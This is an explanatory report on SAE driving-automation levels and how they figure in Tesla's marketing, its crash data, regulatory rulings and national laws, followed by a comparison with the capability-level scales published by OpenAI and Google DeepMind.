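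Respondents were more likely to think each behaviour in the survey was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name. The IIHS reported that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe, compared with 3% for the others. About 800 people judged each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is much too large to be due to chance.

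The survey measured opinions, though. Few respondents had driven a car with such a system, and in a real car they would have seen instructions and warnings. The interviewers did not mention the manufacturers, but by 2018 many people knew from the news that Autopilot was Tesla's, so some respondents were probably judging Tesla's reputation rather than the name.

Later research suggests the name is only part of the problem. In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety briefed 90 people on the same driver-assistance system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for one group and "DriveAssist" for the other. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system and were more willing to do other things while it drove. But the researchers also stressed convenience to that group and limitations to the other, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of what else people were told.

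In 2022 the IIHS published a survey of about 600 people who regularly used partial automation. Of the Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. The name "Super Cruise" implies less automation than "Autopilot", but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The comparison is rough because different people buy Cadillacs and Teslas, but it suggests that what a system lets drivers do matters at least as much as its name.

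SAE International's *Naming Methodology for Driving Automation Systems* (2022) describes how to use large surveys to find out what drivers expect a feature to do from its name alone. A carmaker could use such a survey to test a name before putting it on a car. The paper also cites the American Automobile Association's count of 20 different names for adaptive cruise control.

Other carmakers also confused people. In 2017, Mobility Engineering's *Time for Standard Naming of Safety Features* criticized Nissan because its officials had told reporters that ProPILOT was a Level 2 assistant, but its marketing executives called it autonomous weeks later.

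### Tesla's crash figures

In its defence, Tesla points out that the manual and the car's screen tell drivers they must pay attention, and that the car warns those who do not. It also argues that the system makes driving safer. In February 2026 Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of FSD driving in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

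How much safer FSD appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* examines the November 2025 edition of Tesla's data. On highways, Tesla reported one major collision per 8.9 million miles with FSD on, one per 5 million for Teslas driven by hand with automatic braking and similar features, and one per 1.5 million for the average American vehicle. Teslas using FSD therefore traveled almost six times as far per major collision as the average vehicle, but only 1.8 times as far as Teslas driven by hand. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct.

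Even the 1.8 figure may make the system look safer than it is. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and Koopman cites reports that it turns itself off in sun glare, so people drive some of the hardest miles. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, whereas federal reporting rules use 30. If FSD drifted towards oncoming traffic and the driver grabbed the wheel, struggled for six seconds and crashed, Tesla would not count that crash against FSD. Counting it as manual driving would bias the comparison further in FSD's favor. Some of the most severe crashes also destroy the equipment that would have reported them.

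The published "U.S. average" for highways is also weak because it relies partly on data from Teslas. Federal crash data do not divide roads as Tesla does, so Tesla took the ratio of highway to other crashes among its own manually driven cars and applied it to the whole country.

At least one error works against Tesla, because the national average leaves out crashes that drivers never report to the police and so looks better than it is. One of Koopman's objections is also weak. He finds a large discrepancy between Tesla's crash ratio for highways versus other roads and the government's death ratio for rural versus urban areas, but the two ratios cover different roads and different outcomes. He concludes only that the figures are too flawed to tell whether FSD is safer on or off, which seems right.

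Tesla's numbers measure a driver and a system working together. A low crash rate could mean that the system seldom errs, or that attentive owners catch its errors. This is also true of the evidence Tesla offers for approval in Europe. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 793,000 miles of testing in eight European countries with no collision due to FSD's performance. At Tesla's rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, one would expect about 0.15 major collisions in that distance, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence of FSD's safety.

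### The recall, the verdict and the California ruling

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD because FSD could break traffic rules at junctions. That December it recalled about 2.03 million cars, almost every one it had sold in the United States, and sent them software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver.

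NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and criticised the name for suggesting that the driver was not in control. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

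In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. George McGee was using Autopilot, with his foot on the accelerator, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His Model S ran through a T-junction into a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury assigned the rest of the blame to McGee. Tesla blamed McGee alone and said it would appeal. Koopman notes that Tesla had denied having crash data that the car had sent it.

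The California case was about the names themselves. After a five-day hearing, an administrative judge concluded that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

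Tesla complied, and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In January, Tesla had already dropped the basic Autopilot feature from new cars in the United States and Canada, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026). New cars there come with adaptive cruise control, but anyone who wants automatic steering has to subscribe to FSD (Supervised), which Electrek (2026) reports now costs $99 a month instead of a one-off $8,000. The ruling therefore removed one misleading name, but Tesla's response steered buyers towards a product whose name implies more automation.

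Tesla is nevertheless contesting the decision. In a complaint dated 13 February, it argued that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser and had not proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

NHTSA has opened or upgraded four more inquiries since October 2025. The first began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people (Xinhua, in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). The second followed nine crashes, one of them fatal (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*). The third concerns the Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel or pedals (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). The fourth is a petition, which becomes a formal investigation only if NHTSA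 grants it (UA.News, *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*).

| Date | Subject | Vehicles | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | FSD running red lights and driving in the wrong lane | 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation |
| March 2026 | Whether FSD detects glare, dust and other poor visibility and warns the driver | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis |
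| Autumn 2026 | Whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards | About 1,000 | Tesla's sworn answers due 30 October 2026 |
| October 2026 | Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Decision on the petition due around 21 January 2027 |

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that the system was active, according to Digital Trends. If his account is true, he fell asleep while using driving automation, as Google's commuter had more than a decade earlier, and the crash was of the same kind that had led Tesla to recall Autopilot.

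### From supervised cars to robotaxis

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with ten or twelve Model Ys, each with an employee on board to supervise. On 22 January 2026 it began counting miles driven without a supervisor on board. The total had reached 3.1 million by 18 October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. About two thirds of those miles were in Austin, and the rest were in Dallas, Houston, Orlando, Tampa and Miami.

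According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, the service had added Fort Worth and San Antonio by November. It also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with a driver in every car. In mid-November, Texas had 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars on its register of driverless vehicles, though Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* points out that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers.

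On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether this included supervised trips, but it probably did. In July, Tesla had reported just over 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). From then until mid-October the fleet averaged about 31,000 driverless miles a day. To reach 10 million by December without counting supervised trips, it would then have had to average about 150,000 a day.

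The robotaxis' early crash record was poor. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, almost all with monitors on board. This rate of one crash every 57,000 miles is four times the rate Tesla gives for minor collisions by average drivers. The comparison is harsh on Tesla because robotaxi operators have to report contacts so slight that most people would not mention them.

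The driverless miles look better. Tesla reports no injuries in the 3.1 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, taxis only as safe as human drivers would have about a one in 9,000 chance of causing none. But Tesla chose the benchmark, which would overstate the expected number of crashes if the taxis keep to slower streets than the drivers in the comparison. The expected number of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists was only a little over 0.5, so a count of zero is not yet meaningful evidence of safety. Waymo's record covers far more driverless miles and has been peer reviewed.

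AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which the site produced with AI and then edited, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data, at a median speed of 1 mph. Tesla reported four of the eight Cybercab crashes, which happened in its driverless service, under automated driving. It reported the other four, which involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, as Level 2. If those cars were testing software for the driverless taxi, they were Level 4 prototypes under J3016.

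### The case for the gradual route

Tesla's supporters can fairly point out that its customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with FSD by February 2026, about 40 times the 200 million that Waymo had reached by August. If an odd situation, such as a mattress falling off a lorry at dusk, occurs once every 10 million miles, Tesla's fleet would have met it about 820 times and Waymo's about 20. Tesla's advantage is smaller than this ratio, because a car does not send its maker everything it records, and when a driver takes over, Tesla cannot see what the system would have done next.

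Customers also paid for the development. A subscription brings in $1,188 a year, so a million subscribers would bring in about $1.2 billion a year. Ford's partner Argo, which had no such income, closed partly for lack of investors. FSD also works in thousands of towns that no robotaxi company plans to serve. If FSD does prevent crashes, more people would have died had Tesla held it back until it could drive alone, but that argument depends on the disputed figures.

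It is unclear whether Tesla needed its customers' miles. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix after roughly 20 million miles on public roads, so a huge fleet of supervised cars is not a requirement. Tesla relies on cameras without lidar, and may need more examples to compensate. Both companies took about 11 years, Waymo from the start of Google's project in 2009 and Tesla from the announcement of Autopilot. The risks fell on different people, however, because Tesla's approach exposed other road users, without their consent, to cars supervised by untrained customers.

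Tesla's last steps were also much like Waymo's. Tesla put employees in the taxis as monitors, kept the taxis to fixed areas, and removed the monitors city by city. It went from a Level 2 feature that works almost anywhere to a Level 4 service in a few cities, rather than raising its customers' cars to Level 3 and then to Level 4. FSD (Supervised) remained at Level 2.

In November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). The car costs $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month, and Tesla aimed to deliver the first ones in five Texas cities in December. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla cannot make the owner responsible for supervising the driving.

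## Laws that use the levels and classifications that replace them

The buyer of a Cybercab cannot be its driver, so somebody else has to be responsible for how the car drives. American and Chinese authorities have approached such questions by writing J3016's levels, or a national version of them, into binding rules. Germany made a similar distinction in its own words, and the United Kingdom decided not to base its law on the levels. J3016 describes its roles as technical, not legal, so it can establish that a fallback-ready user has to respond to an alarm, but not that this person has to pay a speeding fine.

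### The United States

NHTSA's May 2013 scale ran from Level 0 to Level 4, according to the Center for Automotive Research's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview and Comments*. It gave Google's car as an example of Level 3. Level 4 covered any car that could do all the safety-critical driving without a person, whether or not it was confined to certain roads. SAE's scale divides such cars between its Levels 4 and 5.

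NHTSA dropped its own scale three years later, when its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) adopted the SAE definitions for consistency. The policy drew a line between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over responsibility for watching the road. It called cars at Level 3 and above "highly automated vehicles", and most of the policy concerned them. NHTSA expected makers to classify their own systems. It would review their choices and tell a maker if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The policy was only guidance, and NHTSA did not intend the states to turn its guidance for makers into law.

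The levels acquired legal force in June 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driving automation. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines each level as "the same as" the one in J3016. The reporting requirements depend on the level of the system that was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

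| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

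Suppose a car scrapes a motorway barrier and has to be towed away, but nobody is hurt and no air bag inflates. The company has five days to report the crash if a Level 4 feature was steering, but does not have to report it if a Level 2 feature was. This makes raw crash totals misleading, because robotaxi companies have to report many minor collisions that makers of Level 2 cars do not.

The order also limits a company's freedom to choose the lower category. It treats a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished version is meant to be one, even with a safety driver on board. That definition may cover the Cybercab test cars that Tesla reported as Level 2. NHTSA notes that under earlier versions of the order, some companies mistakenly reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and others did the reverse.

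The order lasts three years from when it was issued in April 2025. NHTSA has announced a plan to make the reporting requirement permanent through an ordinary regulation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

States regulate drivers, testing and liability, and some of them draw the same line between Level 2 and Level 3. California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and its regulations define them as Level 3 and above. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the law did not apply because an employee was monitoring each car. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg fifteen months later.

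### Germany

The 2017 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act permits "highly or fully automated" driving functions and lets drivers look away from the road while using them. These terms come from the BASt categories rather than SAE's numbered levels, and correspond roughly to SAE Levels 3 and 4. The person who switches on such a function is still legally the driver and must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when it is obvious that the function can no longer work as intended.

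The car must record when control passes between the person and the system, so that a court can tell which was driving. The amendment also raised the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries caused by the automated function from €5 million to €10 million.

A second amendment, in 2021, allowed cars to operate without a driver in areas that a state authority has approved. This corresponds to Level 4, although the law does not use that term. The owner must provide a "technical supervisor", who can shut the car down remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously.

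The owner of a German car is liable to crash victims even if nobody was at fault, and must carry insurance for this. The rule applies at both Level 0 and Level 4, so a victim can be paid without proving whether a person or the system was driving. The car's classification matters more for the driver's defence and for the insurer, which may try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

### China

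China's national classification is a recommended standard and imposes no duties by itself, but its levels now determine which of two mandatory safety standards a car must meet. The classification was still the current version in November 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide whose compiler used language models and advises readers to check the official texts.

China's Level 2 standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Chinese government reported in July 2026 that 70% of new passenger cars had Level 2 systems. The standard sets separate requirements for features that stay in one lane, features that change lanes, and features that follow a route. Makers must also provide instructions and training, because the system depends on its user. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, steering wheels will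 have to detect human skin, because some drivers had hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand.

China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, announced on 4 August 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended one from 2024. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Independent testers will check this on tracks, on roads and in simulation, after a review of the maker's safety documents. At Level 3, the car must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

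In China, makers will have to tell users the system's level, its operational design domain, its limits and how the user's role changes, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The SAE committee had recommended stating the level and the domain together, and China will make this compulsory from Level 3 upwards.

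The two standards are technical standards for the product, so City News Service goes too far in presenting them as making carmakers partly liable for crashes at Levels 3 and 4. Liability depends on China's Civil Code and Road Traffic Safety Law, as the Supreme People's Court confirmed in September 2026. The court added that when a defect in a Level 2 car and a driver's mistake together cause a crash, the victim may claim from both the driver and the maker or seller.

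Under a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, if a car ran a red light while its automated driving function was active, the maker or importer would be held responsible for the violation unless it could prove that the function did not cause it. A car with only driver assistance would count as an ordinary car, so its driver would be held responsible. The draft has had its first reading but is not yet law.

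Some local rules also begin at Level 3. In Shenzhen, Level 3 and 4 cars have to send operating data to a government platform before they can be registered. They may not carry hazardous materials or serve as school buses while driving themselves.

### The reward for staying at Level 2

Under all these rules, the most important change comes between Levels 2 and 3, and the manufacturer decides a feature's level. A company that declares Level 3 must do more testing and reporting, and is more likely to be blamed when something goes wrong. If it instead requires the driver to keep watching, it can sell much the same hardware without most of those burdens.

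In an invented example, 100,000 cars each drive 2,000 miles a year with a motorway feature on, and the feature is involved in one injury crash every 10 million miles, or 20 crashes a year. If each crash costs $500,000 in compensation, the annual total is $10 million, or $100 per car. A maker that pays all of this at Level 3 but a tenth of it at Level 2 saves $90 per car each year by choosing Level 2, or $900 over ten years. The real saving could be larger, because the same system would probably crash more often at Level 3, where the driver doesn't have to watch the road.

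Companies have used the lower category to avoid regulation. Tesla told California that its city-driving software was Level 2, which kept the software outside the state's rules on testing autonomous vehicles. California accepted this, although it had rejected a similar argument from Uber about its Volvos.

The incentive to classify a system as Level 2 has limits. A company that wants to run taxis without drivers cannot call them Level 2, because Level 2 requires a driver to supervise the system. The classification also does not guarantee protection in court, as Tesla found in Miami. Some makers want the higher level for its prestige. A Chinese proposal would allow blue-green lamps, which show when a car is driving itself, only on cars at Level 3 or above.

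Regulators can also reduce the incentive by imposing more duties at Level 2, as China's new standard and UN Regulation 171 do. This narrows the gap in cost but not in liability.

### The British alternative

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent more than three years studying automated vehicles before publishing a joint report in January 2022. They found the SAE levels useful as a vocabulary for engineers but unsuitable as legal categories. A court has to decide whether the person in the driving seat is to blame, and the levels were not written for that purpose. Level 3 was the most difficult because its user is neither a driver nor a passenger. The Commissions also wanted a regulator to decide whether a car was safe enough to drive itself, whereas under J3016 the developer assigns the level.

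Parliament largely followed their advice in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets a two-part *self-driving test*. The maker must have designed the vehicle so that a feature can drive it "autonomously", and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

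A company called the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. Some features will need a *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but is not driving. If the car speeds while the feature is on, the company answers to the regulator and the user-in-charge commits no offence. The user-in-charge still has to insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts, and becomes the driver again when the time allowed for a takeover runs out. Other vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will oversee their journeys.

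A user-in-charge resembles J3016's fallback-ready user, but the two have different duties when part of the car breaks. Under J3016, a Level 3 user is expected to react to a burst tyre even without a request from the car. The Commissions thought that someone told not to watch should have to respond only to a clear and timely demand from the car. A system that relied on its user to notice the burst tyre could therefore be Level 3 and still fail the British test.

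The Act does not remove the incentive to choose the lower category. A vehicle passes the test only if its maker intended it to drive without monitoring, and no maker has to apply. A company that tells drivers to keep watching can still sell its system as driver assistance and leave the driver responsible for the driving. However, the Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could confuse people into thinking it drives itself.

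Most of the scheme depends on regulations that ministers have to write. In 2025 the government consulted on the safety principles and on which words, such as "self-driving", to reserve for authorised vehicles. It aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 under a separate permit.

International rules are also moving towards direct tests of safety. In June 2026, the UN vehicle-rules forum adopted a global framework for automated driving systems that requires makers to manage safety throughout a system's life, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). China's standard for Levels 3 and 4 combines levels with direct tests. A car's level determines which standard applies to it, and the car must then pass tests to show that it is safe enough.

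### One path to full automation

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, social researchers who interviewed developers of self-driving cars, object to the levels themselves as well as to how companies use them. They argue that a numbered scale suggests that automation grows in a straight line, that it replaces human work as it grows, and that more of it is better. This makes Level 5 look like the natural goal. They call Level 5 "utopian" because a car that manages the streets of Phoenix would struggle in Rome or New Delhi.

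Their other main complaint is that the scale gives too little attention to a vehicle's surroundings. London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since 1987. Both use simple automation, which works because nothing else can use the track. Cars also depend on their surroundings, including road markings, maps, digital connections and the behaviour of cyclists and pedestrians. A city that wants safer transport might do better to change a junction than to wait for more capable cars, but the SAE levels direct attention to the car. Waymo's taxis in Arizona and the pods that run on their own track at Heathrow Airport are both Level 4, although they have little in common.

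Stayton and Stilgoe want descriptions that start with the conditions a system needs, without numbered levels. An existing idea of this kind is to grade stretches of road by the digital support they give to automated vehicles. Stayton and Stilgoe also want regulators to distinguish testing from deployment, because a prototype with a safety driver has the dangers of supervised driving, whatever level of automation its makers hope to reach. They wrongly claim that such a prototype can be no higher than Level 3 under SAE's definitions. J3016 classifies it by its intended design, which supports their point that Level 4 poorly describes what happens on the road during a test.

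J3016 does state that its levels don't rank systems by merit, and its definition of an operational design domain can include roads, weather and traffic. The levels also gave engineers the shared terms they needed. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* adds that later editions covered fleet operations and remote assistance centres, so the committee did look beyond the car. SAE published that report, so it isn't an independent judgement, but the legal record partly supports it. NHTSA could write an enforceable reporting order quickly because companies already knew what Level 2 meant.

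The reply is less convincing about the operational design domain. J3016 lets a developer state the domain alongside the level but provides no scale or standard list for describing it, and "Level 4" can appear in a headline with no mention of the domain.

Most legal purposes seem to need fewer than six levels. The most important distinction in the American, German, Chinese and British rules is whether a person has to watch the road. A second is whether somebody must be ready to drive. Hardly any legal duty depends on the difference between Levels 0 and 1 or between Levels 4 and 5.

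### Operating modes and the driver's eyes

Some alternative classifications keep little besides those two lines. Koopman, the safety engineer who wants lawmakers to define Level 2+, has proposed four *operating modes* based on what the person is responsible for.

- **Assistive:** the person drives, and the car helps, for example by preventing a skid.
- **Supervised:** the car steers and controls its speed, while the person watches the road and is responsible for stepping in.
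- **Automated:** the car is responsible for driving safely, and the person looks after other matters, such as whether the passengers are wearing seat belts.
- **Autonomous:** the car operates without relying on anybody on board for safety.

He treats testing as a separate case, in which a trained driver supervises an unfinished system. This solves the problem of the Level 4 prototype, because the category describes what is happening now, not what the developer intends.

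In 2023, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, proposed four categories based on what the driver's eyes and hands may do: eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off, and no driver. Each must be stated with a domain, as in "eyes-off on motorways". An eyes-off car must also be able to reach a safe stop if the driver does not respond. The categories closely match Mobileye's product range, so they also serve its marketing, but buyers can understand them without explanation.

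The table applies the schemes to a feature that steers and controls speed on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to watch the road. The last column shows what changes if the maker redesigns the feature so that the driver may read a book until the car signals the driver to take over.

| Scheme | Hands-free, driver watching | Driver may look away |
|---|---|---|
| J3016 | Level 2 | Level 3, or Level 4 if the system always performs the fallback itself |
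| Koopman's modes | Supervised | Automated |
| Mobileye's categories | Eyes-on/hands-off | Eyes-off/hands-off |
| UK Act | Not self-driving, so the person is the driver | Can be authorised with a user-in-charge if it passes the test |

All four schemes separate the two versions. Only Mobileye's labels the first as hands-free, which carmakers have tried to convey to buyers with "Level 2+". Koopman's term "supervised" makes the driver's job clearest, because it is an instruction as well as a description. Engineers, and owners who want to sleep while the car drives, need to know whether the car may ever require its user to bring it to safety, and only J3016 makes that distinction.

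Another option is to keep the levels and translate them into plain language. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a short guide for the public, describes Level 2 as "You're driving, but you're assisted with both steering and speed". In its description of Level 3, the person is not driving but must drive if prompted in order to stay safe. The guide treats a level and a domain together as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do.

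None of these labels prevents a maker from choosing the category with the fewest duties. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, therefore propose liability rules that do not depend on the label. A court would ask whether the "computer driver" had been as careful as the law requires a human driver to be, and the maker would pay if it had not. The human driver's share of the blame would depend on whether they had a realistic chance to take over.

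## The levels that AI laboratories use to describe progress

Most laws on automated cars depend on only one or two distinctions, mainly whether a person has to watch the road. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each used a longer scale of numbered levels since 2023, but the scales rank different things, and only Google DeepMind's researchers have said they modeled theirs on the driving levels.

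### OpenAI's five levels

The Bloomberg article *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (Metz, 2024) describes a five-level scale that OpenAI showed its staff at a meeting in July 2024. Senior executives had drawn up the levels and considered them a work in progress.

| Level | Name | Description reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Systems that converse in ordinary language |
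| 2 | Reasoners | Systems that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | Systems that can help with invention |
| 5 | Organisations | Systems that can do the work of a whole organisation |

The executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. That September the company released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it had reached Level 2 and that Level 3 would follow fairly quickly.

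Such a claim is hard to check because the descriptions omit most of what an outsider would need, including which problems a reasoner has to solve, how often it may fail, and who decides whether it qualifies. The "several days" in the description of agents is more definite, but an agent could work badly for that long, and the description doesn't state whether a person checks its work along the way. Level 5 is the vaguest, because organisations range from corner shops to airlines.

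Even the word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. A program that plans its own work but stops every ten minutes for approval would be an agent under Anthropic's definition but arguably not under OpenAI's.

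OpenAI's levels also don't build on one another as SAE's do. A system can help with invention without being able to act for days on somebody's behalf. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, paired a language model with a program that scored its suggestions, and found new solutions to an old problem in combinatorics. It arguably qualified for Level 4 when OpenAI's most capable public systems were at Level 1. OpenAI's scale is best read as a forecast of the order in which products would arrive, whereas the SAE committee insisted that its own levels were not such a forecast.

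### The research intern and the dates

OpenAI has described its later targets in different terms. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set two goals in October 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI was to have an AI assistant that could do research as well as an intern, and by March 2028 it was to have a stronger system that could work as a researcher. He warned that the company might fail to meet these goals.

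On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its first goal, a "research intern", "according to our measurements". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge the results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The next goal is an automated researcher, which OpenAI also describes as working under human supervision.

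The announcement does not mention the five levels, and the intern would be hard to place among them. Level 3 was described in 2024 in terms of the days an agent spends working, whereas the intern is defined by the days a person would have needed for a task, which an agent might finish in an hour. OpenAI now talks mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on his blog that he thought this was the company's "new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

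OpenAI supported its claim with measurements of how its research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, they were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Time that agents spend on failed work also raises the figure.

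The success rates are more informative about the intern. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. The success rates generally rose from January to July. But in the six months before the announcement, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

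The success rate can therefore be much higher than the share of tasks that agents complete without help. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks of that length and succeed at 70, but a person steps in on 38 of those 70. The success rate is 70%, but the agents have completed only 32 tasks without help. These numbers are invented, but the share of successes that involved an intervention is consistent with OpenAI's "over half".

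An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was failing, since a researcher may interrupt with a better idea. OpenAI nonetheless writes that its agents need "significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks. This is compatible with its definition, because an intern works under direction. The claim to meet that definition may well be true, but it is modest, since the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how often a person may step in. In the text of the announcement, OpenAI gives an intervention rate only for tasks of up to eight hours, although the definition covers tasks of a few days, where agents would probably need more help.

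OpenAI also chose the goal, the measurements and when to declare success. Anyone could see that Ford and BMW had missed their dates for 2021, because the promised cars were not on the road, but nobody outside OpenAI could have seen whether its research department had an automated intern. OpenAI does call its measurements preliminary, and it expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than figures such as the number of experiments do. Outsiders can also compare the intervention rate with whatever the company announces in March 2028.

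The milestone also raised concerns at OpenAI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the same weekend about the dangers of faster progress. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

### Google DeepMind's separate scales

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind acknowledge the SAE driving levels as a precedent. They wrote that the SAE levels had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress in automated vehicles, and they hoped their own framework would similarly provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Their assessment of the SAE levels was generous, because suppliers had by then spent five years selling systems as "Level 2+", which is not an SAE level.

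"Levels of AGI" has a different structure from J3016. It rates how well a system performs separately from how independently people let it work, and it distinguishes narrow systems, built for one kind of task, from general ones.

The performance scale compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English, for example, competes with adults who are fluent and literate in English. Above Level 0, which means no AI, the levels are:

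- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso:** at least at the 99th percentile.
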